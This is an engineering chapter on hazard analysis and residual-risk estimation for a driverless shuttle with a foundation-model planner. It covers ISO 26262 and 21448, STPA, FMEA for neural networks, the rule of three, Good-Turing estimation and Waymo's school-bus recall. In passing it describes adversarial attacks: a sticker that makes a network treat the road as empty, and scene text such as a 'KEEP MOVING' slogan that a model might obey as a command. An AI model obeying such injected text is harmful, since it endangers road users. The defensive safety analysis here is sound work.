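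## Hazard analysis for a model without a list of functions

A conventional hazard analysis examines how each of a system's intended functions could go wrong. The shuttle's developers have no complete list of what their small model can do, and the available methods differ mainly in how much they depend on such a list.

### Hazard analysis and risk assessment, step by step

ISO 26262 prescribes a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) after the item definition. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applies this process to driver-assistance systems on a 12-metre American city bus.

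The analysts first look for malfunctions. Becker and colleagues used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which combines every function with guidewords such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "when not requested". One function of adaptive cruise control is to speed up and slow down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Combining it with "more than intended" identifies a malfunction in which a bus brakes harder than it needs to, which can throw standing passengers to the floor. The researchers derived 235 malfunctions from 55 functions. After adding the results of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they arrived at 18 hazards for the whole vehicle.

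Most of these hazards also exist for cars, but two are specific to buses. A bus can move while a passenger door is open, or stop too far from the kerb for people with limited mobility to get off safely. The open-door hazard applies to the shuttle's planner even though the role statement excludes operating the doors. The planner has no input that indicates whether a door is open, so another component has to prevent the shuttle from setting off when one is.

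The standard leaves the choice of technique to the analysts. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the standard proposes brainstorming, checklists, quality records, field studies and failure mode analysis. The paper cites a review by Van Eikema Hommes, who criticised the standard for giving too little guidance on finding hazards.

Next, the analysts combine each hazard with the situations in which it could occur. Unwanted acceleration, for example, is worse at a junction full of pedestrians than on an empty straight road. ISO 26262 calls each combination a hazardous event, and the analysts rate it on three scales:

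| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
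| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the likelihood that the vehicle is in the situation, whether or not anything goes wrong there. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including those outside the vehicle, to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strict the development must be. Low-risk combinations receive QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. Each cell below gives the results for C1, C2 and C3 in that order:

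| Exposure | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| E2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| E3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| E4 | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that analysts can simply add up the ratings if none of them is zero. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

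Finally, the analysts write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "prevent movement while a passenger door is open". They assign each goal the highest ASIL of the events it covers, and every requirement derived from the goal inherits that ASIL.

If the item definition omits something, HARA omits it too. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, gives the example of potholes. Unless the item definition requires the vehicle to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, driving fast over potholes does not count as a malfunction, and the analysis produces no requirement to prevent it. The shuttle's developers have the same problem with abilities they never asked for. If the model can read, but reading is not among its listed functions, applying the guidewords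 will not lead them to consider that it might misread a slogan.

### Driving on against an officer's hand signal

Suppose the shuttle approaches a junction at 50 km/h with a green light. A police officer in the road holds up a hand to stop it because children are crossing, and the shuttle drives on. The developers excluded junctions where police direct traffic from the ODD. But the shuttle can still reach such a junction before its monitor or the city detects the officer, so the event belongs in the analysis.

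Severity is S3 because a collision at that speed can kill a child. Controllability is C3 because nobody on board can brake, and children who trust the officer will not be watching for a shuttle. The developers might choose E2 for exposure, since officers seldom direct traffic by hand in this city. The total is 8, which gives ASIL B. If an officer stands at one of the junctions every school morning, exposure is E4 and the total of 10 gives ASIL D.

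Becker and colleagues found that ISO 26262 gives no guidance on rating exposure for a vehicle that keeps repeating one route. Driving over railway tracks is rare for vehicles in general, but a bus does it on every trip if the tracks lie on its route. Their study did not concern a particular route, so they used national averages. The shuttle's developers know their routes, so they should count the officers along those routes.

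HARA reasonably rates rare events lower, because an accident that can happen once a decade contributes less risk than one that can happen daily. But this means it requires the least rigour in rare situations, which are the main reason for using a foundation model.

The discount can also mislead when there are many kinds of rare event. Suppose the city has 500 kinds of strange situation, from a marching band to a loose horse, and the shuttle meets each kind once in 10,000 hours. Each kind receives a low exposure rating, even though the shuttle meets one of them every 20 hours. The standard partly addresses this by requiring situations to be broad enough that splitting them up does not lower the ASIL. Instead of rating only encounters with police officers, the developers can rate every case in which a person's instruction overrides the signals, including instructions from school-crossing wardens,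 road workers and firefighters. This would probably raise the exposure by a class or two. However, the developers can only group situations they have thought of.

Werling and colleagues attach numbers to the same reasoning. For a short-lived situation, they calculate:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury

Werling and colleagues give an example with illustrative figures, in which the car ahead of the BMW swerves around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. The BMW meets this situation once every 50 hours. If it fails to react, it always hits the stopped vehicle, and one such collision in ten is fatal. They allow one death per billion hours from this situation, so the system may fail to react in at most one encounter in two million.

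ISO 26262 rates the same situation as S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. The letter doesn't show how demanding the requirement is or how much the shuttle drives. A private car takes weeks to drive for 50 hours, while a shuttle in service for 14 hours a day would meet the situation about twice a week.

At the other extreme, Werling and colleagues consider a tree that falls between the BMW and the car ahead. They estimate that this happens about six times in a billion hours and causes severe injury in one case in ten. They accept the risk without any safety measure, and ISO 26262 does not require a rating for an event this improbable. Accepting the risk is reasonable when developers have identified the event and know its rate, but the shuttle's developers cannot estimate the rate of a situation they have not imagined.

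An ASIL also does not limit how often the model may misread a gesture, because it applies only to faults. Werling and colleagues observe that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify, which does not suit perception. They give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre, which no current system meets every time, however carefully engineers build it. Developing the shuttle's planner to ASIL D would therefore protect it against corrupted memory but would not show that it interprets a raised hand correctly.

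### Ratings without a driver

In driver assistance, many of these ratings are lower because the driver can correct the system's errors. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could turn the steering wheel too hard for the driver to resist, a hazard that calls for ASIL D. If engineers add a simple limit on the steering force, the car may still drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can easily correct that, so the remaining hazard is usually rated QM.

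The shuttle has no driver to correct the drift. The US road-safety agency NHTSA studied how the driver's role affects hazard ratings for systems that keep a vehicle centred in its lane. With an engaged driver, the five hazards it identified ranged from ASIL B to ASIL D. All five were ASIL D at Levels 3 to 5, and also at Level 2 if the design allowed the driver to stop paying attention.

Language models can help engineers draft such an analysis, but they are weak at rating the risks. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine frontier models against HARA records from industry, all about unintended drive force or torque. The models described plausible hazards but classified the risks unreliably. They often left out relevant details of the situation and misjudged controllability. Rating a C3 event as C1, for example, lowers ASIL D to ASIL B. The shuttle's developers could use a language model to suggest hazards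 they had missed, as long as engineers assign the ratings.

### A hazard in a function rated QM

ISO 21448, the standard for dangers that arise without a fault, screens hazards by severity and controllability alone. If both are above zero, developers have to assess whether the residual risk is acceptable. The officer's signal requires this assessment whether the shuttle encounters it daily or once a decade.

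In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, show how the two standards can lead to different conclusions. They analysed a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception system determines whether the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the system wrongly locates the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The car offers the function and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong trajectory, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

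Abbaspour and colleagues rated this event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262. These add up to 6, which gives a rating of QM. They recorded the safety goal as "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, S2 and C2 were enough to require an assessment of the residual risk. (They describe this test in one passage as severity "or" controllability above zero, but they apply "and" in their worked example.) They then derived a requirement that the car use several kinds of sensor to confirm its location.

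Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, for the sake of the example, that the risk was too high, so they demonstrate a gap between the two procedures but don't measure how dangerous the function is. The gap can still easily arise with a foundation model that only advises or supports another component. For the shuttle, an engineer might argue that officers almost never direct traffic on the routes (E1) and can normally step aside (C2). Even with S3, the total is then 6, and the detector that recognises police officers rates QM. The developers would still have to assess under ISO 21448 what happens when the detector misses an officer.

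However, the ISO 21448 screen is a poor guide to priorities for a driverless vehicle. Because no one can take over, the controllability rating is almost always above zero, so nearly every event that can injure someone passes the screen. The screen also leaves out exposure, which developers still have to account for when they estimate the remaining risk.

### Passenger instructions as a source of hazards

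None of these analyses deals with a vehicle that takes instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends HARA to such vehicles with a method called RAISE. It applies the method to SimLingo, a research vision-language-action model (VLA) that drives using a camera and can follow instructions.

Yu and colleagues first write the missing list of functions for SimLingo, which has five items: processing camera information properly, reaching its destination, commenting on the driving situation, aligning its actions, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then choose nine scenarios: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping, and reversing. For each function, they work out how it could fail, what the failure would do in each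 scenario, and how severe, likely, and controllable the result would be. For instance, if SimLingo fails to reject an instruction to reverse, it may hit a pedestrian behind the car.

The extension consists of "safe events", which describe the outcome when the vehicle carries out an instruction that is safe in the scenario. These events need no risk ratings, but they are included because SimLingo has to follow appropriate instructions to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. Without them, a car that refused every instruction would satisfy every safety goal about dangerous instructions.

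Two reusable argument templates in Goal Structuring Notation address the two kinds of event. Developers use the "Reject Instruction" pattern to argue that the vehicle refuses dangerous instructions, and the "Accept Adequate Instructions" pattern to argue that it carries out suitable ones. Both patterns split the claim by scenario and contain placeholders to fill in for the specific vehicle.

The method makes a vague worry about language concrete enough to analyse, but it works only for instructions that someone can label as safe or dangerous in a given situation. "Go after the bus" could mean "follow the bus" or "wait until the bus has gone", and the right label depends on which the passenger meant. Yu and colleagues leave four topics to future work: ambiguous language, adversarial language, conflicts between what the model sees and what it hears, and other driving systems.

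Their evidence also comes entirely from simulation. The safety case for SimLingo gives its context as the CARLA driving simulator, where pedestrians and vehicles behave randomly. High scores there cannot support a claim about real passengers, who may be drunk, frightened or very young.

The list also includes "rejects dangerous instructions", which the developers want SimLingo to do, but listing it as a function does not establish that the model can do it. The list has only five functions, far fewer than a model built on a language model has. In a car with a microphone, the model might treat part of a passenger's phone call as an instruction, and nothing on the list would lead an analyst to consider this.

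The shuttle avoids these hazards because its passengers use buttons. If the operator later adds spoken requests, the developers will have to reopen the analysis and could start from the two patterns.

### Failure tables for a neural network

Engineers also analyse how failures arise inside a system. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they record how each part can fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could produce it.

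In *HySAFE-AI* (2025), Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at NVIDIA give three reasons why both methods are poorly suited to foundation models. The methods treat each part as either working or failed, but a neural network represents the world in continuous numbers, and its failures appear as statistical deviations. They require analysts to trace causes to effects, which is not possible through millions of interacting parameters. They also assume that behaviour is stable over time, but a model's behaviour changes with the sequence of inputs and the surroundings.

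The lack of traceable causes is the most serious of these obstacles. Engineers can define failures in a continuous quantity by setting a threshold, such as counting any trajectory that passes within a metre of a pedestrian as a failure. They can also test a model on sequences instead of single images. But a threshold doesn't identify what caused the model to produce that trajectory, so an end-to-end model would appear in a traditional fault tree as a single box with no causes beneath it.

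Pitale and colleagues respond by opening the box as far as the architecture allows. They assemble a reference design from two published driving models and examine elements such as the training dataset, the part that tracks movement over time and the part that plans the trajectory. They then match typical AI failures to the standard guidewords, so that safety engineers can enter them in a familiar table:

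| AI failure | Guideword | Example on the road | S × O × D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination caused by quantisation | Incorrect value | A phantom pedestrian crossing a highway | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 |
| Failure of reasoning over time | Incorrect value or timing | Mispredicted movement of other road users in bad weather | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 |
| Outdated dataset | Missing value | No awareness of e-scooters | 9 × 6 × 4 | 216 |
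| Hallucination | Incorrect value | Imaginary obstacles | 9 × 6 × 3 | 162 |
| Ignored physical limits | Value too high or low | A 90-degree turn at highway speed | 10 × 5 × 3 | 150 |
| Misinterpreted meaning | Incorrect value | A wrong response to an ambiguous command | 10 × 5 × 2 | 100 |

The last column is the risk priority number, the product of three scores from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). These scales are separate from the ones in HARA. For hallucination caused by quantisation, Pitale and colleagues set severity at 9 because a phantom obstacle can trigger an emergency manoeuvre and a serious accident, occurrence at 7 because unfamiliar inputs are frequent, and detection at 4 because the false objects look plausible. The risk priority number is therefore 252.

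All of these scores are expert judgement, as Pitale and colleagues state, so the ranking is fragile. If another team scored the phantom pedestrian one point lower on each scale, the result would be 8 × 6 × 3 = 144, and the hazard would fall from joint first place to below the 90-degree turn. Hallucination scores 252 with quantisation and 162 without it because Pitale and colleagues judged that rounding makes phantom objects more common and harder to spot. They also estimated that adding runtime monitors to the design would reduce the detection score from 4 to 1, and so the result from 252 to 63.

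The table is still useful as a list of questions. The shuttle's developers quantise their model too, so they can compare it with the unquantised version on the same recordings and count the phantom pedestrians. The count would replace a guess about occurrence with a measurement.

Severity also needs measuring, and a single score may not be enough. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), two members of the same NVIDIA team, later disturbed the inputs of Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters, in 15,968 combinations of video clip and disturbance. In the cases where the disturbance changed the model's explanation of its driving, the failures fell into six distinct bands of severity. Two disturbances with the same average error could differ in their share of severe failures, so an average could hide how often a condition causes serious errors.

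Pitale and colleagues require developers to know how the model is constructed before building such a table. The shuttle's developers can meet this requirement because they trained the small model themselves, but a carmaker that buys a closed model may have to treat the whole model as a single box.

### System-theoretic process analysis on the shuttle

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from a list of commands instead of a list of functions. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of broken parts. Analysts list the commands that pass between the parts of a system and ask when each one would be dangerous. The shuttle's developers can make this list because the role statement permits the model only one kind of output, a trajectory.

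They first name the losses they want to prevent, here deaths and injuries, and the hazards that lead to them, such as the shuttle entering a space that people are using. They then draw the control structure. The planner sends a trajectory to the checker, which passes it to the steering and brakes, and the cameras provide feedback about the street. A separate monitor determines whether the shuttle is inside its ODD. The drawing should include the police officer, whose raised hand is also a command to the shuttle.

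Next, they look for unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which a command can lead to a hazard. For the command "stop before the junction", they might be:

- Not given: the officer is holding back the shuttle's lane, and the planner proposes driving through.
- Given, but dangerous: the planner stops the shuttle across the path of an ambulance that the officer is waving through.
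- Given at the wrong time: the planner proposes the stop 15 metres before the crossing, although the shuttle needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared.
- Given for the wrong duration: the shuttle stops but moves off again before the officer releases it.

The developers then look for the causes of each one. The stop command may be missing because low sun hides the officer's hand, or because the gesture occurred in too few training scenes for the model to learn it. The model may also recognise the officer but still follow the green light, because green lights so consistently meant "go" in the training data.

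Another possible cause is in the role statement. The planner receives current images and two seconds of the shuttle's own motion. If the officer signals and then disappears behind a van, nothing in the planner's inputs indicates that the order to stop still applies. The shuttle would then drive on even if every component worked perfectly.

Some causes lie outside the planner. The city may have forgotten to announce the officer, and the monitor's detector may have failed to recognise the uniform. If the checker tests only for collisions, it may approve the trajectory because the junction is still empty when the shuttle sets off.

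These causes lead to requirements for several parts of the system. For example, the monitor must keep a record that it has detected an officer, and once it has, the shuttle must stop before the junction whatever the light shows. This requirement applies regardless of why the planner failed to propose the stop.

In the STPA of their bus, Becker and colleagues examined 59 control actions and found 476 ways these could be unsafe, along with 694 scenarios that could cause them. In one scenario, the cruise control brakes too hard because it uses a braking profile unsuitable for passengers without seat belts. This can happen without any part failing, so an analysis that looks only for failed parts could miss it.

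STPA considers the worst case without estimating its likelihood, so the developers need other evidence to decide which of several hundred findings matter most. It also does not explain the network's decisions. *RL-STPA*, which covers controllers trained by trial and error, notes that the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for learned ones. The developers can test whether the model never learned the gesture, but they cannot find that cause by inspecting the parameters. STPA is still the best of these starting points for a model without a list of functions, because the list of commands is short and complete by design.

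### Vehicle behaviour and the model's own hazards

The methods described so far mix two questions: what the vehicle might do wrong, and what in the model might cause it. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers should separate them, first defining hazards by the vehicle's behaviour, whatever technology produces it, and only then considering the AI. The group includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon.

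In their example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop in time. The developers can establish this without knowing whether the car uses a neural network or hand-written rules. They then look for the insufficiency behind this behaviour and find that the specification omitted hidden areas from which people might emerge. The AI matters only at this point, because if a trained model perceives the scene, its training data has to include labelled hidden areas.

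Werling and colleagues take the same approach at BMW. False emergency braking can result from a programming error, a flipped bit in memory, a misclassified object or an error in a filter. The danger to the car behind is the same in each case, so they assess it once. This keeps the list of hazards short and stable. When the shuttle's developers replace their student model, "drives on when it has to stop" remains a hazard, and its severity rating still applies.

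Others hold that the technology adds hazards of its own, as Yu and colleagues say of spoken instructions. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner start from five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, heavy demands on computing power, decisions that are hard to explain, implausible outputs and a lack of robustness to small or deliberate changes in the input. They combine HARA with a threat analysis from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, because the same weakness can cause an accident or help an attacker. In one of their threat scenarios, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network treat the road as empty.

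Pavlitska and colleagues analyse perception networks in general, so their work does not show that foundation models are worse. But a general-purpose model adds the possibility that it will treat text in the scene as a command. For example, the slogan "KEEP MOVING" on a van in front of the shuttle could weaken the model's response to a red light.

The behaviour-based view is right that this is a new cause of an old hazard, in which the shuttle drives on when it has to stop. A separate hazard called "obeys text" would add nothing to the severity rating. It would also be misleading, because the shuttle should obey some text, such as a road worker's "STOP" board, and the difficulty is telling which text has authority.

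An analysis that considers only behaviour can miss the slogan on the van. To keep the number of situations manageable, Werling and colleagues include details that affect the consequences of an error and leave out those that might provoke it. They omit rain, for example, because it makes late braking more likely without changing what happens in the collision. By the same rule, the developers would leave out the slogan. Leaving it out works only if they come back to it later, and they will do so only if someone knows that the model might read text.

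The technology can also change the ratings. Exposure ratings are based on situations occurring at some natural rate, but someone who finds an effective slogan can deliberately put it on a hundred vans. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore rate deliberate attacks by feasibility instead of exposure. They rate the sticker attack's feasibility as moderate because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and they rate its risk as high.

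A new interface can create new hazardous behaviour. If a shuttle never reverses in service, letting passengers ask it to reverse introduces the risk of hitting someone behind it. Yu and colleagues are right to treat such instructions as a new source of hazards, and the behaviour-based method can accommodate them once the developers add reversing to the vehicle's description.

It is therefore better to define hazards by behaviour and use knowledge of the model to look for their causes. The shuttle's developers would keep "drives on when it has to stop" as the hazard and list the officer's forgotten signal and the slogan on the van as possible causes. To test the slogan's effect, they could show the model the same red light behind a blank van and behind one with writing, and compare the trajectories.

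## Finding unknown unsafe scenarios and estimating the remaining risk

The shuttle's developers can test the slogan on the van because someone thought of it. ISO 21448 also requires them to look for dangerous situations nobody has thought of, and to show that the ones they miss carry an acceptably low risk. Searching helps only with the scenarios it finds, so the developers need statistics to estimate the risk from the rest. The assumptions behind those statistics often fail for a learned model in a changing city.

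### The four SOTIF areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the shuttle stops for a pedestrian on a marked crossing | Area 2: the shuttle brakes late for wheelchair users at night |
| Unknown | Area 4: the shuttle would give way to a loose horse, though nobody has tested this | Area 3: the shuttle would drive into a mirrored van because the van reflects an empty road |

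The examples in the bottom row are possible only with hindsight, since anyone who writes a scenario down already knows about it.

When the developers discover the mirrored van, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. They may then retrain the model, add a sensor or keep the shuttle off that street. Once tests confirm that the change works, the scenario moves to area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that verification concentrates on area 2 and validation on area 3.

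According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard requires developers to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) meets their acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which they judge release acceptable. Area 3 therefore does not have to be empty, and its size depends on how often its scenarios occur and how much harm they do.

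### Expert analysis and road data

The search begins with a desk analysis, in which experts take a weakness of a sensor, an algorithm or the specification and ask which road conditions would expose it. For example, a camera engineer knows that low sun washes out an image and that wet asphalt reflects sunlight, so the team can look for east-facing crossings that the shuttle passes in the early morning. This analysis is inexpensive and can start before a vehicle exists. It finds triggering conditions whose mechanism somebody understands. Engineers can use optics to predict trouble with low sun, but they have no comparable theory for predicting which slogans a pretrained model will respond to. Experts also tend to examine conditions one or two at a time and miss failures that need four or five at once.

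Recorded driving contains situations that no expert would have listed. The developers can search the shuttle's logs for hard braking, narrow gaps, and disagreements between the planner and the checker, then turn each case they find into a test. They can also replay old recordings through new software, although Betschinske and colleagues warn that replacing or moving a camera can make the recordings unrepresentative.

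The scenarios the developers find in their logs depend on the filter they use. A search for hard braking and narrow gaps would miss a shuttle that drives smoothly past an officer's raised hand without coming close to anyone, which is one of the most serious errors it could make. Rare situations may also be missing from the logs. If a situation arises once in 1,000 hours on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 hours of recordings do not contain it. Collecting more data does not help if the gap comes from how the developers collect it. For example, a shuttle that runs only until nine in the evening will never record the street sweepers that come out at ten.

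### Simulation search and generated scenarios

The developers can use a simulator to create situations that the logs lack. For example, they might simulate a child stepping out between parked cars and vary the child's speed, the gap between the cars and the speed of the shuttle. Random sampling chooses these values without using earlier results, whereas an optimising search uses each result to choose the next trial, for instance by moving towards values that leave less room between the shuttle and the child. The search can run thousands of trials overnight and is good at finding the values at which safe behaviour turns into a collision.

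It cannot find anything the simulator leaves out, such as reflections in a mirrored van. It can also miss failures between the values it tries. A shuttle that stops for a child walking at 1.0 metres per second and for one walking at 1.5 might not stop in time for one walking at 1.2, because a learned model could switch between "pedestrian" and "scooter rider" and react too late. Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that safe behaviour at two tested values does not, in general, guarantee safe behaviour between them.

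The share of failures in an optimising search is also a poor estimate of the failure rate on the road, because the search is designed to find bad cases. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the test as in traffic, each failure in it counts as one thousandth of a failure. To calculate this weight, developers need to know how common the situation is in traffic, which they cannot know for a situation nobody has observed.

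Foundation models can themselves propose scenarios. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini et al., 2025) surveys this work and argues that older methods often produce unrealistic cases with little variety. Language models write descriptions or scripts for a simulator, diffusion models generate images and video, and world models predict how a scene will develop. Because a language model is trained on accounts of carnival floats, burst water mains and escaped livestock, it can suggest combinations that would not occur to a team of engineers. It is less likely to suggest things that people rarely write about. If it comes from the same family as the shuttle's teacher model, it may also share the gaps in that model's knowledge, and its scenarios would then leave out situations that the shuttle has not learned to handle.

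Hodge and colleagues tested such a generator on a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room, in the right order, without hitting obstacles. The robot had already been trained on 15 million random layouts. One language model wrote new layouts and a second criticised them, because the researchers had found that a single model was too inclined to confirm its own work. The simulator ran each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, collided more than 24 times or reached less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the program prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompted for something new. The whole system ran on a laptop.

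The researchers compared 512 of the language model's obstacle layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, using 25,600 runs for each method. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with one to ten random obstacles and in 79.6% with five to ten. It succeeded less often and collided more in the language model's layouts. One layout, with obstacles packed around the starting point, caused 144 collisions in 50 runs. Because the model also described each layout in words, the researchers could group the layouts where the robot did poorly and identify "dense clusters" near the start as a triggering condition.

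The generated layouts covered less of the room than the random ones. The model tended to produce regular patterns, such as lines, arcs and diamonds, and one of the random sets also contained a very bad layout by chance. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because it usually used the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the numbers in the random layouts varied. A random generator that always used the maximum would have been a fairer baseline.

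For a road vehicle, the study mainly shows that a generator that needs little compute can concentrate on a system's weak spots. The "unknown" scenarios it found were all arrangements of tiles and obstacles, because the layout format could not describe anything else. The shuttle's developers would face the same limit. A language model may suggest a mirrored van, but they can use the suggestion only if their simulator can render one.

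### The rule of three

Developers need to estimate what they have missed, however long they search. The simplest method uses the number of miles driven without incident.

Suppose the shuttle causes a certain kind of harm at an average rate of r per mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of n miles without an event is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, the developers set this chance to 5%:

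e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the shuttle would have had at least a 95% chance of causing an event in those n miles. ISO 21448 generalizes the formula, setting the required distance at −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the chance of passing a system whose rate is exactly the acceptable one.

*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) made this calculation famous. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet is no worse, its operator needs 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the shuttle's operator has 20 vehicles, each driving 14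 hours a day at an average of 20 km/h, they would cover about 2 million kilometres a year and need more than 200 years.

Even a system that is safer than the limit can fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of driving the whole distance without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If a death occurs after 200 million miles, the operator cannot keep driving until the average improves, because every extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. An operator who wants to allow for one death must decide this before the test starts and plan for about 435 million miles.

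Developers can shorten the distance by accepting less confidence. Betschinske and colleagues note that the example in ISO 21448 uses only 67% confidence, which reduces the factor from 3 to about 1.1. They consider this hard to justify without a sound argument.

Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour as the rate an automated vehicle would have to stay below to match an average German driver. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without an accident would show this, and the 20 shuttles could drive them in about three years. But a low rate of minor accidents does not prove a low rate of deaths, because a model that parks perfectly may still misread a police officer's signals.

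### The Good-Turing estimate

The rule of three treats all events of the same severity alike, but the developers also want to know how many kinds of unexpected event they have yet to see. I. J. Good published a method for estimating this in 1953, building on an idea Alan Turing had used in wartime codebreaking.

Suppose the developers log every surprising event in the shuttle's first year, such as a rejected trajectory or a call to the remote operator. They collect 2,000 events and sort them into kinds. Sixty of these kinds, including the loose horse, appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of events:

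60 ÷ 2,000 = 3%

To see why this works, imagine removing one event from the log and checking whether its kind appears among the other 1,999. It is absent only if the removed event was one of the 60. So 3% of the events would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, and the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is also about 3%.

The 20 shuttles together drive about 100,000 hours a year. A surprising event occurs about every 50 hours of driving, and one of a new kind about every 1,670 hours, which the fleet drives in six days. The operator should therefore expect an unfamiliar kind of situation roughly once a week and consider this rate before removing the safety drivers.

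### Where the assumptions fail

Both methods assume that events are independent and that the test resembles later service. The rule of three assumes a constant rate of harm, and Good-Turing assumes a fixed mix of events. Good-Turing also depends on how people sort the events. If the developers merge "school-crossing warden" and "road worker with a sign" into one kind, its estimate can fall even though the shuttle has not become safer.

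Rare and varied events are a problem even when all these assumptions hold. The 3% might consist of 3,000 kinds, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of being the next surprise. A second year of driving would then reveal only about 60 of them, reducing the figure from 3% to 2.9%. Even if the developers fixed every new problem they saw, almost all the others would remain.

Street traffic also changes. Electric scooters appeared in many cities within a few months, so records from the year before could not have included them. Software updates can also change which situations are difficult, because a new version of the model may handle familiar ones poorly. Both problems have occurred with Waymo's robotaxis.

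#### Stopped school buses

Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that kept cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After this change, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as an obstacle to the school bus, and the car moved off.

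Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the behaviour, but the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by the time NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

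The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a human remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator.

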